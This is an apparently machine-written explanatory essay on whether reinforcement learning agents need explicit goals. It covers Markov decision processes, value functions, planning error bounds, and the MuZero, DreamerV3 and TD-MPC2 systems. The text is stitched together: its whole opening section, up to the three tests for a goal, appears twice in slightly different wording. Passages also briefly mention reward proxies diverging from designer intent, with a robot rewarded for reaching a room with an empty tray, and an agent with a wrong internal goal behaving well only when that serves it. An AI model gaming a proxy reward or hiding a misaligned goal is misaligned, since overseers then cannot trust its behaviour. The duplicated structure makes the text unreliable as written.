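# When Reward Alone Is Enough for a Learning Agent, and When It Needs Explicit Goals

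## The parts of a reward-driven agent, and what counts as having a goal

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Reward is a number the agent receives after each step, and the learning procedure adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total. Such agents have beaten the best human players at backgammon and Go. Many of them hold a rule for choosing actions, or estimates of future reward, but no description of the result they achieve, such as a won game or a parcel in the right place. Other agents do hold such a description and use it to guide their actions. For example, a robot arm may receive a photograph of a tower of blocks and move until the scene on the table matches it.

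Researchers disagree about whether a capable agent needs an explicit representation of its goal, or whether reward and good predictions are enough. The disagreement is partly about what "goal" means. The word has at least four meanings in this field, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, treats defining it precisely as work that mathematicians still have to do.

### The decision process

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2020) defines it by six parts: a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in; a set of actions; a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after each action; a reward function, which assigns a number to each such step; a distribution over starting states; and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next state and reward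 depend only on the present state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, points out that this restricts the description of the state more than it restricts the world. The state has to include everything from the past that still matters for the future.

Suppose, for example, that an agent moves along a row of six rooms, numbered 1 to 6. It can step left or right, but stepping left from room 1 leaves it where it is. Entering room 6 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one complete run). Every other step gives 0. The room number is a proper state because how the agent reached a room makes no difference to what can happen next.

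The quantity to maximise is the return, the discounted total of the rewards still to come:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

A reward on the next step counts in full, and each further step of delay multiplies it by γ. With γ = 0.9, a reward on the fifth step is multiplied by 0.9⁴, or about 0.656. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task has no end. For example, a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. Discounting also makes a reward worth more the sooner it arrives. An exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a designer who gives a maze robot +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discount, and then finds that the robot shows no improvement. Without a discount, escaping after ten thousand steps yields the same total reward as escaping after ten.

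A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state; it may be a rule with chance in it. The value of a state under a policy is the return to expect from that state if the agent follows the policy from then on, and the value function is the full set of these numbers. In the six rooms they depend heavily on the policy:

| Room | Value if the agent always steps right | Value if it tosses a fair coin each time |
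|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.703 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.298 |
| 2 | 0.729 | 0.212 |
| 1 | 0.656 | 0.174 |

Neighbouring values hang together through the Bellman equation. The value of a state equals the expected reward on the next step plus γ times the expected value of the state that follows:

v(s) = E[r + γ·v(s′)]

For the agent that always steps right, room 3 is worth 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For the coin-tosser, it is worth 0.9 times the average of its two neighbours' values, 0.212 and 0.450, or 0.298.

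The agent has to estimate the numbers in this table from experience. The term "value function" usually refers to the learned estimate as well as the true quantity. The simplest way to estimate a room's value is to average the returns that followed each visit to it. That average approaches the true value as the number of visits grows without limit.

The remaining part, a model, is optional. It is the agent's prediction of what follows from an action, such as "stepping right from room 3 leads to room 4 and a reward of 0". A model-free agent has no model. It may instead store a value for each action in each room, such as 0.81 for right and 0.656 for left in room 3, and take the action with the higher value. A model-based agent can calculate these values by simulating the steps, which is called planning when the agent does it while choosing an action. Moerland and colleagues reserve the term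 "model-based reinforcement learning" for agents that combine a model with a learned policy or value function that covers the whole state space. An agent may learn its model or be given one. The Go program AlphaGo Zero had its model from the start, because the rules of Go determine how each move changes the board.

### Four things that go by the name of goal

Suppose that the six rooms are a hospital corridor and the designer wants medicines to reach the ward in room 6. That wish is one thing people mean by the agent's goal, and it lies entirely outside the agent. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* advises designers to choose rewards so that an agent that maximises them also achieves what the designers want, but nothing guarantees the match. A robot that enters room 6 with an empty tray still earns its full reward of 1. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) writes r* for the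 reward function that would express the designer's preferences and r̂ for the proxy that the agent optimises. The two can differ because the designer and the agent observe different things. In the version of the problem that *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) calls "objective goals", they have separate streams of observations, and the designer's may be richer, as when the designer sees the tray but the robot may not.

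Textbooks most often use "goal" to mean the reward function. In this sense every reinforcement learner has a goal by definition, so a claim that such agents "need goals" would be empty. The reward function need not be inside the agent. Sutton and Barto place the calculation of reward in the environment, because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. They also advise designers to reward the outcome they want, not the means of achieving it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces and lose the game.

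A value function ranks states without recording why some are better than others, so someone watching the trained agent might mistake a high-value state for its goal. The agent always moves from room 4 to room 5, which has a value of 1, but it receives no reward for entering room 5. That value depends on the reward in room 6, the layout of the rooms and the agent's own policy. If the door between rooms 5 and 6 were bricked up, every true value would fall to 0, but the reward function would stay the same.

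The last meaning of "goal" is a variable inside the agent that describes an outcome. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of agents that set their own targets, takes this meaning from psychology, where Elliot and Fryer defined a goal as a mental representation of a future object that an organism is committed to approaching or avoiding. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) describe a related idea, a policy that plans towards internally represented goals, meaning one that consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, add that such representations combine with one another and with new knowledge. In the corridor, the variable could be as simple as g = 6, but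 it would still need a convention for interpreting it. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that methods with an explicit goal often don't specify whether the agent should end in the goal state or just pass through it, and so leave unclear which reward function the goal corresponds to.

The dispute about whether agents need goals is a dispute about this variable.

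### Why behaviour does not settle it

An observer cannot in general tell from an agent's behaviour whether the variable exists. The forum essay *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* repeats an example from the AI researcher Rohin Shah. One noughts-and-crosses player searches through the possible continuations for the best move, and another looks its move up in a giant table. They play identically, but only the searcher seems to most people to be pursuing a goal. The essay proposes that this is the difference between model-based and model-free agents. A commenter objects that large model-free game players also look goal-directed, and that goal-directedness is a matter of degree. Both are reasonable views of how we describe agents, but neither shows what is inside them.

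*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the descriptive question into a calculation by comparing two kinds of explanation for a system's movements. One treats the system as a "device" that maps inputs directly to outputs, and the other treats it as an "agent" that optimises a specified function. If both start out equally probable, Bayes' rule gives the probability of the agent explanation as its likelihood divided by the sum of the two likelihoods. In the test case, a triangle moves through a grid with four coloured balloons, and each agent explanation takes one balloon as the triangle's destination. The method measures how well a goal explains what an observer has seen, so it can favour the agent explanation even for a system that only reacts. The paper's example is the policy network of AlphaGo, an earlier Go program, which plays at a high level without any search but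 can be described far more briefly by "it wants to win" than by a list of its weights.

An agent can thus be well described in terms of goals even if it has no goal variable. Behaviour can also mislead when an agent does have an internal goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behaviour with probes of a model's internal activity, partly because a system with the wrong internal goal could still behave well whenever good behaviour served that goal.

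### Three tests for an explicit goal representation

Looking at how the agent works is more useful. An explicit goal representation must be separable, meaning that an engineer can point to the part of the agent that holds it, apart from the model, the policy and the value function. It must also be swappable, so that putting a different description in the same place redirects behaviour with no further learning. Psychologists use a related manipulation to study goal-directed action in rats. Finally, action selection must use the representation. If a robot stored "destination: room 6" in a log file that no other component opened, that entry would not be one of the robot's goals.

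I would not count the table of values for the six rooms as a goal, even though it is also a separate object that action selection uses and that someone could replace, as the swapping test requires. To send the agent to room 2 instead, they would enter 1 for rooms 1 and 3, 0.9 for room 4, 0.81 for room 5 and 0.729 for room 6. These numbers encode the route to room 2 from every other room, so somebody has already done the relearning outside the agent, whereas changing g from 6 to 2 supplies no information about routes.

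## The parts of a reward-driven agent, and what counts as having a goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each step, and the learning procedure adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total. Such agents have beaten the best human players at backgammon and Go. Many reinforcement learning agents have a rule for choosing actions, or estimates of future reward, but no description of the result they achieve, such as a won game or a delivered parcel. Others have such a description and use it to choose their actions. For example, a robot arm may receive a photograph of a tower of blocks and move until the scene on the table matches it.

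Researchers disagree about whether a capable agent needs this kind of explicit goal representation or whether reward and good predictions are enough. Part of the disagreement is over the word "goal", which has at least four meanings in this field. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) still describes defining it precisely as a task for mathematicians.

### The decision process

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. In *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2020) define it by six parts: a set of states, the situations the agent can be in; a set of actions; a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after each action; a reward function, which assigns a number to each such step; a distribution over starting states; and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present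 state and action. As *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, points out, this restricts the description of the state more than it restricts the world, since the state must include everything about the past that still matters for the future.

For example, suppose an agent moves through six rooms in a row, numbered 1 to 6. It can step left or right, but stepping left from room 1 leaves it in place. Entering room 6 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one complete run). Every other step gives a reward of 0. The room number is a proper state because how the agent reached a room doesn't affect what can happen next.

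The quantity to maximise is the return, the discounted total of the rewards still to come:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

A reward on the next step counts in full, and each further step of delay multiplies it by γ. With γ = 0.9, a reward on the fifth step counts 0.9⁴, or about 0.656. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task has no end. With the same γ, a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10. Discounting also gives the agent a reason to reach a reward sooner. In an exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a designer gives a maze robot +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discount, and finds that the robot shows no improvement. Without a discount, an escape after ten thousand steps earns as much as an escape after ten.

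A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state; it may be a rule with chance in it. The value of a state under a policy is the return to expect from that state if the agent follows the policy from then on, and the value function is the full set of these numbers. In the six rooms they depend heavily on the policy:

| Room | Value if the agent always steps right | Value if it tosses a fair coin each time |
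|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.703 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.298 |
| 2 | 0.729 | 0.212 |
| 1 | 0.656 | 0.174 |

Neighbouring values hang together through the Bellman equation. The value of a state equals the expected reward on the next step plus γ times the expected value of the state that follows:

v(s) = E[r + γ·v(s′)]

For the agent that always steps right, room 3 is worth 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For the coin-tosser, it is worth 0.9 times the average value of the two neighbouring rooms (0.212 and 0.450), or 0.298.

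The agent has to estimate the numbers in this table from experience. The term "value function" usually covers both the learned estimates and the true values. The simplest way to estimate a room's value is to average the returns that followed each visit to it. That average approaches the true value as the number of visits grows without limit.

The remaining part, a model, is optional. It is the agent's prediction of what follows from an action, for example that stepping right from room 3 leads to room 4 with a reward of 0. A model-free agent has no model. It may store a value for each action in each room, such as 0.81 for right and 0.656 for left in room 3, and take the action with the larger value. A model-based agent can calculate such values by simulating the steps, which is called planning when done at the moment of choice. Moerland and colleagues reserve the term "model-based reinforcement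 learning" for agents that combine a model with a learned policy or value function for the whole state space. An agent may learn its model or be given one. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, had its model from the start because the rules of Go determine how each move changes the board.

### Four things that go by the name of goal

Suppose that the six rooms lie along a hospital corridor and the designer wants medicines to reach the ward in room 6. People sometimes call this wish the agent's goal, although it is not part of the agent. A robot that enters room 6 with an empty tray still earns its full reward of 1. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses r* for the reward function that represents the designer's preferences and r̂ for the proxy that the agent optimises. The two can differ simply because the designer sees something that the agent doesn't, such as the empty tray. *Settling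 the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) uses the label "objective goals" for the case in which the designer and the agent have separate streams of observations, and the designer's may be richer.

Textbooks usually treat the reward function as the agent's goal. By that definition every reinforcement learner has a goal, so the claim that such agents need goals would be trivially true. Yet the reward function need not be inside the agent. Sutton and Barto place it in the environment, because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. They also say that designers should use reward to specify what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. For example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game.

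A value function ranks states but doesn't record why some are better than others. The trained agent always moves from room 4 to room 5, which has a value of 1, so an observer might locate the agent's goal in the value function. But entering room 5 gives no reward. Its value comes from the reward next door, the layout of the rooms and the agent's own policy. If the door between rooms 5 and 6 were bricked up, every true value would fall to 0, while the reward function would stay the same.

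Finally, a goal can be a variable inside the agent that describes an outcome. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, takes this meaning from the psychologists Elliot and Fryer, who define a goal as a mental representation of a future object that an organism is committed to approaching or avoiding. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) use a similar meaning in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, where a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, add that such representations combine with one another and with new knowledge.

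The dispute about whether agents need goals is about this variable, which in the corridor could be as simple as g = 6. Even a variable this simple needs a convention for interpreting it. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that methods with an explicit goal often don't specify whether the agent should end in the goal state or only pass through it, which leaves unclear which reward function the goal corresponds to.

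### Why behaviour does not settle the matter

An observer cannot always tell from behaviour whether the variable exists. The forum essay *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* discusses an example from the AI researcher Rohin Shah, in which one noughts-and-crosses player searches through the possible continuations for the best move and another looks its move up in a giant table. They play identically, but most people see only the searcher as pursuing a goal. The essay compares this difference to the one between model-based and model-free agents. A commenter objects that powerful model-free game players also seem goal-directed, and that goal-directedness is a matter of degree.

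*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses Bayes' rule to compare two explanations of a system's movements. A "device" explanation maps inputs directly to outputs, while an "agent" explanation names a function that the system optimises. If the two start with even odds, the probability of the agent explanation is its share of their total likelihood. The test case was a triangle moving through a grid with four coloured balloons, and each agent explanation named one balloon as the destination. The method measures how well a goal explains observed behaviour, and a system that only reacts can score highly. The paper's example is the policy network of AlphaGo, an earlier Go program. The network plays at a high level even without search, and "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of it than a list of its weights.

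So a description in terms of goals can fit an agent very well even when the agent has no goal variable. Behaviour can also fail to reveal a goal that an agent does have. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behaviour with probes of a model's internal activity, partly because a system with the wrong internal goal could still behave well whenever good behaviour served that goal.

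### Three tests for an explicit goal representation

Looking at how the agent works is more useful. An explicit goal representation must be separable, meaning that an engineer can point to the part of the agent that holds it, apart from the model, the policy and the value function. It must also be swappable, so that replacing it with a different description redirects the agent's behaviour without further learning. (Psychologists use a related manipulation to study goal-directed action in rats.) Finally, the agent must use it to select actions. If a robot stores "destination: room 6" in a log file that no other component reads, that entry is not one of the robot's goals.

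The swapping test does not make the table of values for the six rooms a goal, even though the table is also a distinct object that action selection uses and someone could replace. To send the agent to room 2 instead, someone would have to enter 1 for rooms 1 and 3, 0.9 for room 4, 0.81 for room 5 and 0.729 for room 6. These numbers encode the way to room 2 from every other room, so whoever worked them out has already done the relearning outside the agent. Changing g from 6 to 2, by contrast, supplies no information about routes.

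A thermostat passes all three tests. Its set temperature is separate from its switching rule, turning the dial replaces that temperature, and the rule compares it with the measured temperature at every moment. The thermostat therefore has an explicit goal, even though it has no reward, model or learning, so having an explicit goal is evidently not a sign of competence. It is less clear whether a thermostat is an agent. Orseau and colleagues find it about equally easy to describe as a device and as an agent. *Discovering Agents* (2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if the consequences of its actions changed. An existing thermostat doesn't meet that definition, though a thermostat together with the people who designed it does.

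A chess program with a value network is almost the reverse case. The network estimates the result of the game from a given position, and years of human study may not produce moves as good as those chosen using its estimates. But the network has no separate part that represents winning as the goal. A programmer could flip the sign of the estimates to make the program play to lose, but this gives only one alternative aim, and the estimates would still be based on both sides playing to win. Making the program play for stalemate would require retraining. If the program also searches ahead, the search contains a rule that scores checkmate as a win, and a programmer can rewrite that rule in one line. The change takes effect only in positions from which the search reaches the end of the game. Everywhere else, the program relies on network estimates that still reflect the old aim.

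The robot with a target picture clearly passes the test. Its policy computes movements from both the camera image and the target picture, and a new picture calls for new behaviour. Swapping the picture works only as far as the robot's training generalizes to the new one, so the test is better understood as measuring the range of pictures the robot can handle than as a yes or no.

The hard case is an agent that stores a learned copy of its reward function. PlaNet, Ngo and colleagues' example, has three learned components, which estimate the current state, predict the next state, and predict the reward in a state. To act, it generates many candidate sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, adds up the predicted rewards, and refines its plan towards those with the highest totals. By the tests alone, PlaNet counts as having a goal, because the reward predictor is separable, the planner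 uses it, and replacing it would change the plan at once.

The agent's copy of the reward function may not describe an outcome. It gives a number for any state, but finding the states with the highest numbers takes a search. This hardly matters when the reward is attached to one recognisable result, as in the corridor, where the list 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 specifies the goal as well as g = 6 does. But when a robot learning to walk is rewarded continuously for forward speed, there is no distinct result for the copy to describe. Ngo and colleagues make a similar distinction, counting PlaNet's reward model as holding goals when it has learned robust representations of desirable outcomes. Storing a copy of the reward function is also not enough for an agent to have a goal. The agent could use the copy only to train a value function and then act on the values, in which case replacing the copy would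 not change its behaviour until the value function had been retrained.

### Need in principle and need in practice

Whether an agent needs an explicit goal is two questions, and arguments often confuse them. The first is whether, in principle, an agent with unlimited experience and computation could do everything worth doing using only reward, a model and a value function. For a single fixed decision process, there is little reason to doubt that it could. Moerland and colleagues note that at least one optimal policy always exists, and a policy is only a mapping from states to actions. An explicit goal could therefore be necessary in principle only if no reward function captures some aims, or if rewards change.

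The other question is what an agent can learn with the data and computation it has. The corridor requires only five stored values. Backgammon has roughly 10²⁰ positions, and an agent can visit only a tiny fraction of them, so the guarantee that averages converge to the true values is of little help. Even more values are needed when the task can change. An agent that might be sent to any room in a thousand-room building would need about a million stored values, one for each pair of current room and destination. A planner that reads its destination from a variable can use one model of the building for all thousand destinations, provided the model is accurate and there is time to search it.

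## How a model and a value function choose actions without a goal

### One decision, step by step

An agent with a model and a value function can choose an action in four steps. It proposes some actions, predicts the reward and next state that would follow each one, adds the predicted reward to the discounted value of the predicted state, and takes the action with the highest total:

score(a) = r + γ·v(s′)

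In room 3 of the hospital corridor, the agent can step left or right. The model predicts that left leads to room 2 and right leads to room 4, both with a reward of 0. Under the values for an agent that always steps right, stepping left scores 0 + 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.656 and stepping right scores 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the agent steps right. If the result of an action depends on chance, the agent averages the score over the possible results.

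None of these steps uses a description of room 6. Room 6 enters the calculation only when the agent is in room 5, where the model predicts that stepping right gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Stepping right then scores 1, and stepping left scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The agent compares these two scores without checking whether a predicted room matches a destination.

The model does predict a reward for entering room 6, and an engineer could edit that prediction. Suppose she changes the predicted reward to 1 for entering room 2 and 0 for entering room 6, but leaves the values alone. In room 4, the agent still steps right, because room 5 still has a value of 1. In room 5, it steps left, because the edit reduced the score for stepping right to 0. It then moves back and forth between the two rooms forever. When a reward is more than one step away, an agent that looks only one step ahead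 depends entirely on its value function.

### Why the choice is optimal when the numbers are exact

Looking one step ahead may seem short-sighted when the reward is five steps away, but the values already take the later steps into account. Let v*(s) be the highest return that any policy can achieve from state s. These optimal values satisfy a version of the Bellman equation in which the agent takes the best action in every state:

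v*(s) = max over a of E[r + γ·v*(s′)]

An agent with an exact model and exact optimal values always picks an action that attains this maximum. From room 3 it therefore collects 0.9 × v*(4) = 0.9 × 0.9 × v*(5) = 0.81, and no policy can do better. In a task with no end, the same substitution can continue indefinitely. After n steps, the part of v* that the agent has not yet collected as reward is multiplied by γⁿ, which shrinks towards zero. The converse also holds. *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2013) states that a policy is optimal if and only if it is greedy with respect to the optimal values, meaning that it always takes an action with the highest score.

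The agent can often choose the right actions with much less accurate values than these, because errors matter only when they change which action ranks highest. The coin-tosser's values are far too low for an agent that heads for room 6, with 0.212 for room 2 instead of 0.729. But they rise steadily from room 1 to room 5, so an agent that is greedy with respect to them also steps right everywhere.

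### What errors in the values cost

Suppose the model is exact, but each value may be wrong by up to ε. When the agent compares two actions, it may overestimate one resulting state by ε and underestimate the other by ε, and both errors count at a discount of γ. One choice can therefore cost at most 2γε. If the agent makes such a mistake at every step, the discounted losses add up to at most

2γε + γ·2γε + γ²·2γε + … = 2γε/(1 − γ)

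*TD-M(PC)²* (2025), a paper on planning for continuous control, includes this bound among its lemmas. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.9, which is almost as large as the highest value in the corridor, 1.

Errors of 0.05 can cause most of that damage. The true values of rooms 1 and 2 are 0.656 and 0.729. If the agent estimates them at 0.706 and 0.679, then stepping left in room 1, which leaves it where it is, scores 0.635, and stepping right scores 0.611. The agent therefore walks into the end wall forever and loses the entire 0.656. Errors of this size are harmless in the other rooms, because right beats left there by at least 0.138 and the errors can shift that difference by at most 0.09.

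Looking further ahead makes the agent less dependent on its values. In h-step lookahead, the agent simulates h actions in a row, adds up the discounted rewards, and uses the value function only for the last state:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γʰ⁻¹rₕ + γʰ·v(sₕ)

The agent then takes the first action of the best sequence and plans again from wherever it ends up. With an exact model, the bound on the loss falls to 2γʰε/(1 − γ). This is because the best one-step score in a state is a new estimate of that state's value. Its error is at most γε, since only the discounted part can be wrong. Repeating this h − 1 times leaves an error of at most γʰ⁻¹ε, which replaces ε in the one-step bound. With the same numbers as before, the bound is about 0.59 for five steps and 0.12 for twenty.

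These are worst cases, and the agent does better in the corridor. It can reach room 6 from any room within five simulated steps, so it can count the reward directly instead of relying on an estimate. From room 1, stepping right five times scores 0.656. Every other sequence ends before reaching room 6 and scores at most 0.59 × 1.05 = 0.62, even if the agent overestimates the value of room 5 by 0.05.

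A short lookahead without a value function would be useless in room 1, because every sequence of three steps scores 0. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) describes the same problem in robot control, where planning over a fixed number of steps finds only locally good behaviour. Its method solves this by adding a learned value to the score at the end of each simulated sequence.

Real agents also have imperfect models and imperfect searches. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) analyses this case, and *TD-M(PC)²* gives the bound in full. The bound still multiplies the value error by γʰ, but it also includes a term for model error, which depends on the length of the lookahead, and a term for the search's failure to find the best action sequence. A longer lookahead therefore relies less on the values and more on the model.

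### What the model has to predict

A model that predicts what a robot's camera will see in the corridor could try to predict every pixel, including the posters on the walls, but most of that detail is irrelevant to which way the robot should go. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) works out what a model can leave out. Given a set of policies and a set of functions that assign a number to each state, such as value functions, two models are value equivalent if they give the same E[r + γ·v(s′)] in every state, for every policy and every function v in those sets.

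Even a false model can meet this requirement. For example, under the policy that always steps right, a model might predict that a step from room 3 leads to room 5 with probability 0.474 and leaves the robot in room 3 with probability 0.526, when in reality it always leads to room 4. The average value of the two predicted rooms is 0.474 × 1 + 0.526 × 0.81 = 0.9, which is the value of room 4, so the score for stepping right is correct. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such a model as misspecified in a way that suits the task, since it can give correct values even when it predicts the wrong observations.

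The false model fails once it also has to work with the coin-tosser's values, because the average is then 0.490 while room 4 is worth 0.450. Grimm and colleagues prove that enlarging the set of policies or the set of functions never allows additional models, and that only a perfect model remains when the sets include all policies and all functions. To test whether leaving things out helps, they used randomly collected experience to train some models to predict the next state and others to match the Bellman updates, and they limited the capacity of both. The models trained to match the updates led to better policies in a four-room maze, a simple catching game and a pole-balancing task, especially when capacity was very limited.

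A weaker requirement is enough for planning. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) requires only that the model give the correct value function for each policy in a chosen set. Even when the set includes every policy, many different models meet this requirement, because a model can predict anything about features that never affect value. A policy that is optimal in any of these models is also optimal in the real environment.

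So an agent can in principle act optimally without an accurate description of its surroundings or of the outcome it brings about. But which details its model can leave out depends on the reward function. If the robot earns its reward whether or not its tray is empty, a value-equivalent model may leave out the tray, and that model will be of little use if the reward later depends on the medicines.

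### MuZero, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) presented MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans with a model of this kind. One part of its neural network turns recent observations into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. Another part takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A third estimates the value of a hidden state and suggests promising actions. Training compares these predictions, up to five steps ahead, with the rewards and returns that followed and with the actions that MuZero's search preferred. Training doesn't require the hidden states to resemble the board or the screen.

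MuZero chooses a move using Monte Carlo tree search, which runs repeated simulations through a tree of possible continuations. Each simulation favours actions that have a high estimated value, or to which the policy gives a high probability and which the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network predicts a reward and a value, and the search uses the discounted total to update its value estimate for every action along the way. After 800 simulations in a board game, or 50 in an Atari game, MuZero picks its move according to how often the search tried each one.

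AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, had the rules of the game and used them to score any finished game its search reached. MuZero's search always uses the network's value, even for a position that is already checkmate. The network has learned what positions are worth from rewards of −1, 0 and +1. A programmer can therefore no longer change the chess program's aim by rewriting one line.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was about 20 times that of human testers, and it beat R2D2, the best earlier model-free program, in 42 of them. Planning while playing helped much more in Go than in Atari. In Go, increasing the thinking time from a tenth of a second to 50 seconds per move added more than 1,000 Elo points, roughly the gap between a strong amateur and the strongest professional (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues,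 *MuZero*, 2020). In Atari, scores levelled off at around 100 simulations per move, and MuZero played well even with a single simulation, which means following its policy without any search.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested whether MuZero's model is value equivalent, using two control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. The model predicted rewards accurately over short stretches, but its errors grew with the number of steps, even for MuZero's own behaviour. The errors were largest for sequences of actions that MuZero would rarely take. When the search instead treated all actions as equally promising and estimated values by random play inside the model, it failed completely in two of the three tasks. MuZero's learned policy thus saves time by proposing actions and also keeps the search in the region where the model is reliable.

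*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamerV3, an agent that doesn't plan when it acts. During training, it uses its model to imagine sequences of 16 steps, scores them with predicted rewards and values, and adjusts its policy to make the better actions more likely. Afterwards it follows the policy. With a discount factor of 0.997, a value at the end of 16 steps keeps 95% of its size, so the agent relies heavily on its value function in long tasks.

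DreamerV3 used the same settings to learn more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, robot control and three-dimensional mazes. It was also the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human data or a prepared series of easier tasks. To get a diamond, a player has to obtain a sequence of 12 items. Rewards are sparse, and an episode can last 36,000 steps. Every DreamerV3 agent that Hafner and colleagues trained found diamonds, though *TransDreamerV3* (2025) points out that the method succeeds only occasionally.

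DreamerV3's model learns mainly by reconstructing its inputs, not by following the value equivalence principle. Hafner and colleagues found that this reconstruction signal contributed more to performance than the reward and value predictions did. Value equivalence therefore defines the minimum a model must get right, which is not necessarily the best thing to train it on. A richer training signal may help a model generalize when data is scarce, according to He and colleagues.

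A robot cannot list all its possible actions, because each joint can move by any amount. TD-MPC2 therefore samples and refines sequences of actions, much as PlaNet does, but it takes some of the sequences from a learned policy and scores all of them with the h-step formula. It carries out only the first action before planning again. Hansen and colleagues tested it on 104 simulated control tasks, with actions of up to 39 dimensions, and reported better results than DreamerV3 and a leading model-free method. But in Hafner and colleagues' own comparison on 20 control tasks, DreamerV3 matched TD-MPC2 when the agents received direct measurements of the robot's body and outperformed it when they saw only images, so it is hard to say which is better overall.

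Later systems keep the same basic design and address particular weaknesses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, covers four descendants of MuZero: EfficientZero, Gumbel MuZero, Sampled MuZero and Stochastic MuZero. Gumbel MuZero plays Go well with only two to four simulations per move. When the DreamerV3 paper appeared in 2025, EfficientZero held the record on a test that allows two hours of play per Atari game. *TransDreamerV3* suggests that DreamerV3's limited memory may cause trouble in long tasks, and adds a transformer, the type of network behind language models. *TD-M(PC)²* constrains the policy that TD-MPC2 learns. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (May 2026) still used the smallest version of DreamerV3 as a baseline for new methods.

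### One network for many tasks

MuZero and DreamerV3 learned each task with a separate agent, so their long lists of tasks don't show that a single agent can switch between tasks without a goal. In Atari, MuZero's input consists of the last 32 frames and the last 32 actions. The input doesn't need a label for the game because each agent has only one reward function. Hafner and colleagues leave a single world model for all domains to future work.

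Hansen and colleagues trained one large version of TD-MPC2 on 80 tasks and gave it a task vector. All five components take this vector as input: the encoder, which turns observations into a hidden state; the model of what follows an action; the reward predictor; the value function; and the policy. Training adjusts the numbers in the vector along with the rest of the network, and they don't come from a human description of the task.

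The corridor shows why the agent needs this input. Suppose the robot has to go to room 6 half the time and room 2 the other half. In room 4, stepping right is worth 0.9 on the first task and 0.729 on the second, and the values for stepping left are reversed. A network given only the room number can at best learn the average, which is 0.815 for both actions. More experience wouldn't help, since the averages are already correct.

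The agent would not need a task vector if its observations revealed the task, as the picture on the screen reveals which Atari game is running. Because observations don't always reveal the task, Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, has the agent infer what it needs to know about its environment from past observations and actions, but gives the task to its policy as a separate input.

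A task vector is close to an explicit goal representation. It is separate from the network, the agent uses it to choose actions, and swapping in the vector of another task from training redirects the agent immediately. But it doesn't have to describe any outcome, and nobody can write down the vector for a new task in advance. For a new task, Hansen and colleagues start with the vector of a similar task or a random one, then train further.

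### When reward, a model and values are enough

An agent that chooses actions in this way can do without an explicit goal when these conditions hold:

- The task stays the same, or the agent's observations reveal which task it faces.
- A reward function can express what the designer wants, and the agent receives that reward function.
- The agent gets enough experience to learn from. For DreamerV3 in Minecraft, this meant 100 million steps, or about 100 days of play. MuZero's main Atari results took 20 billion frames.
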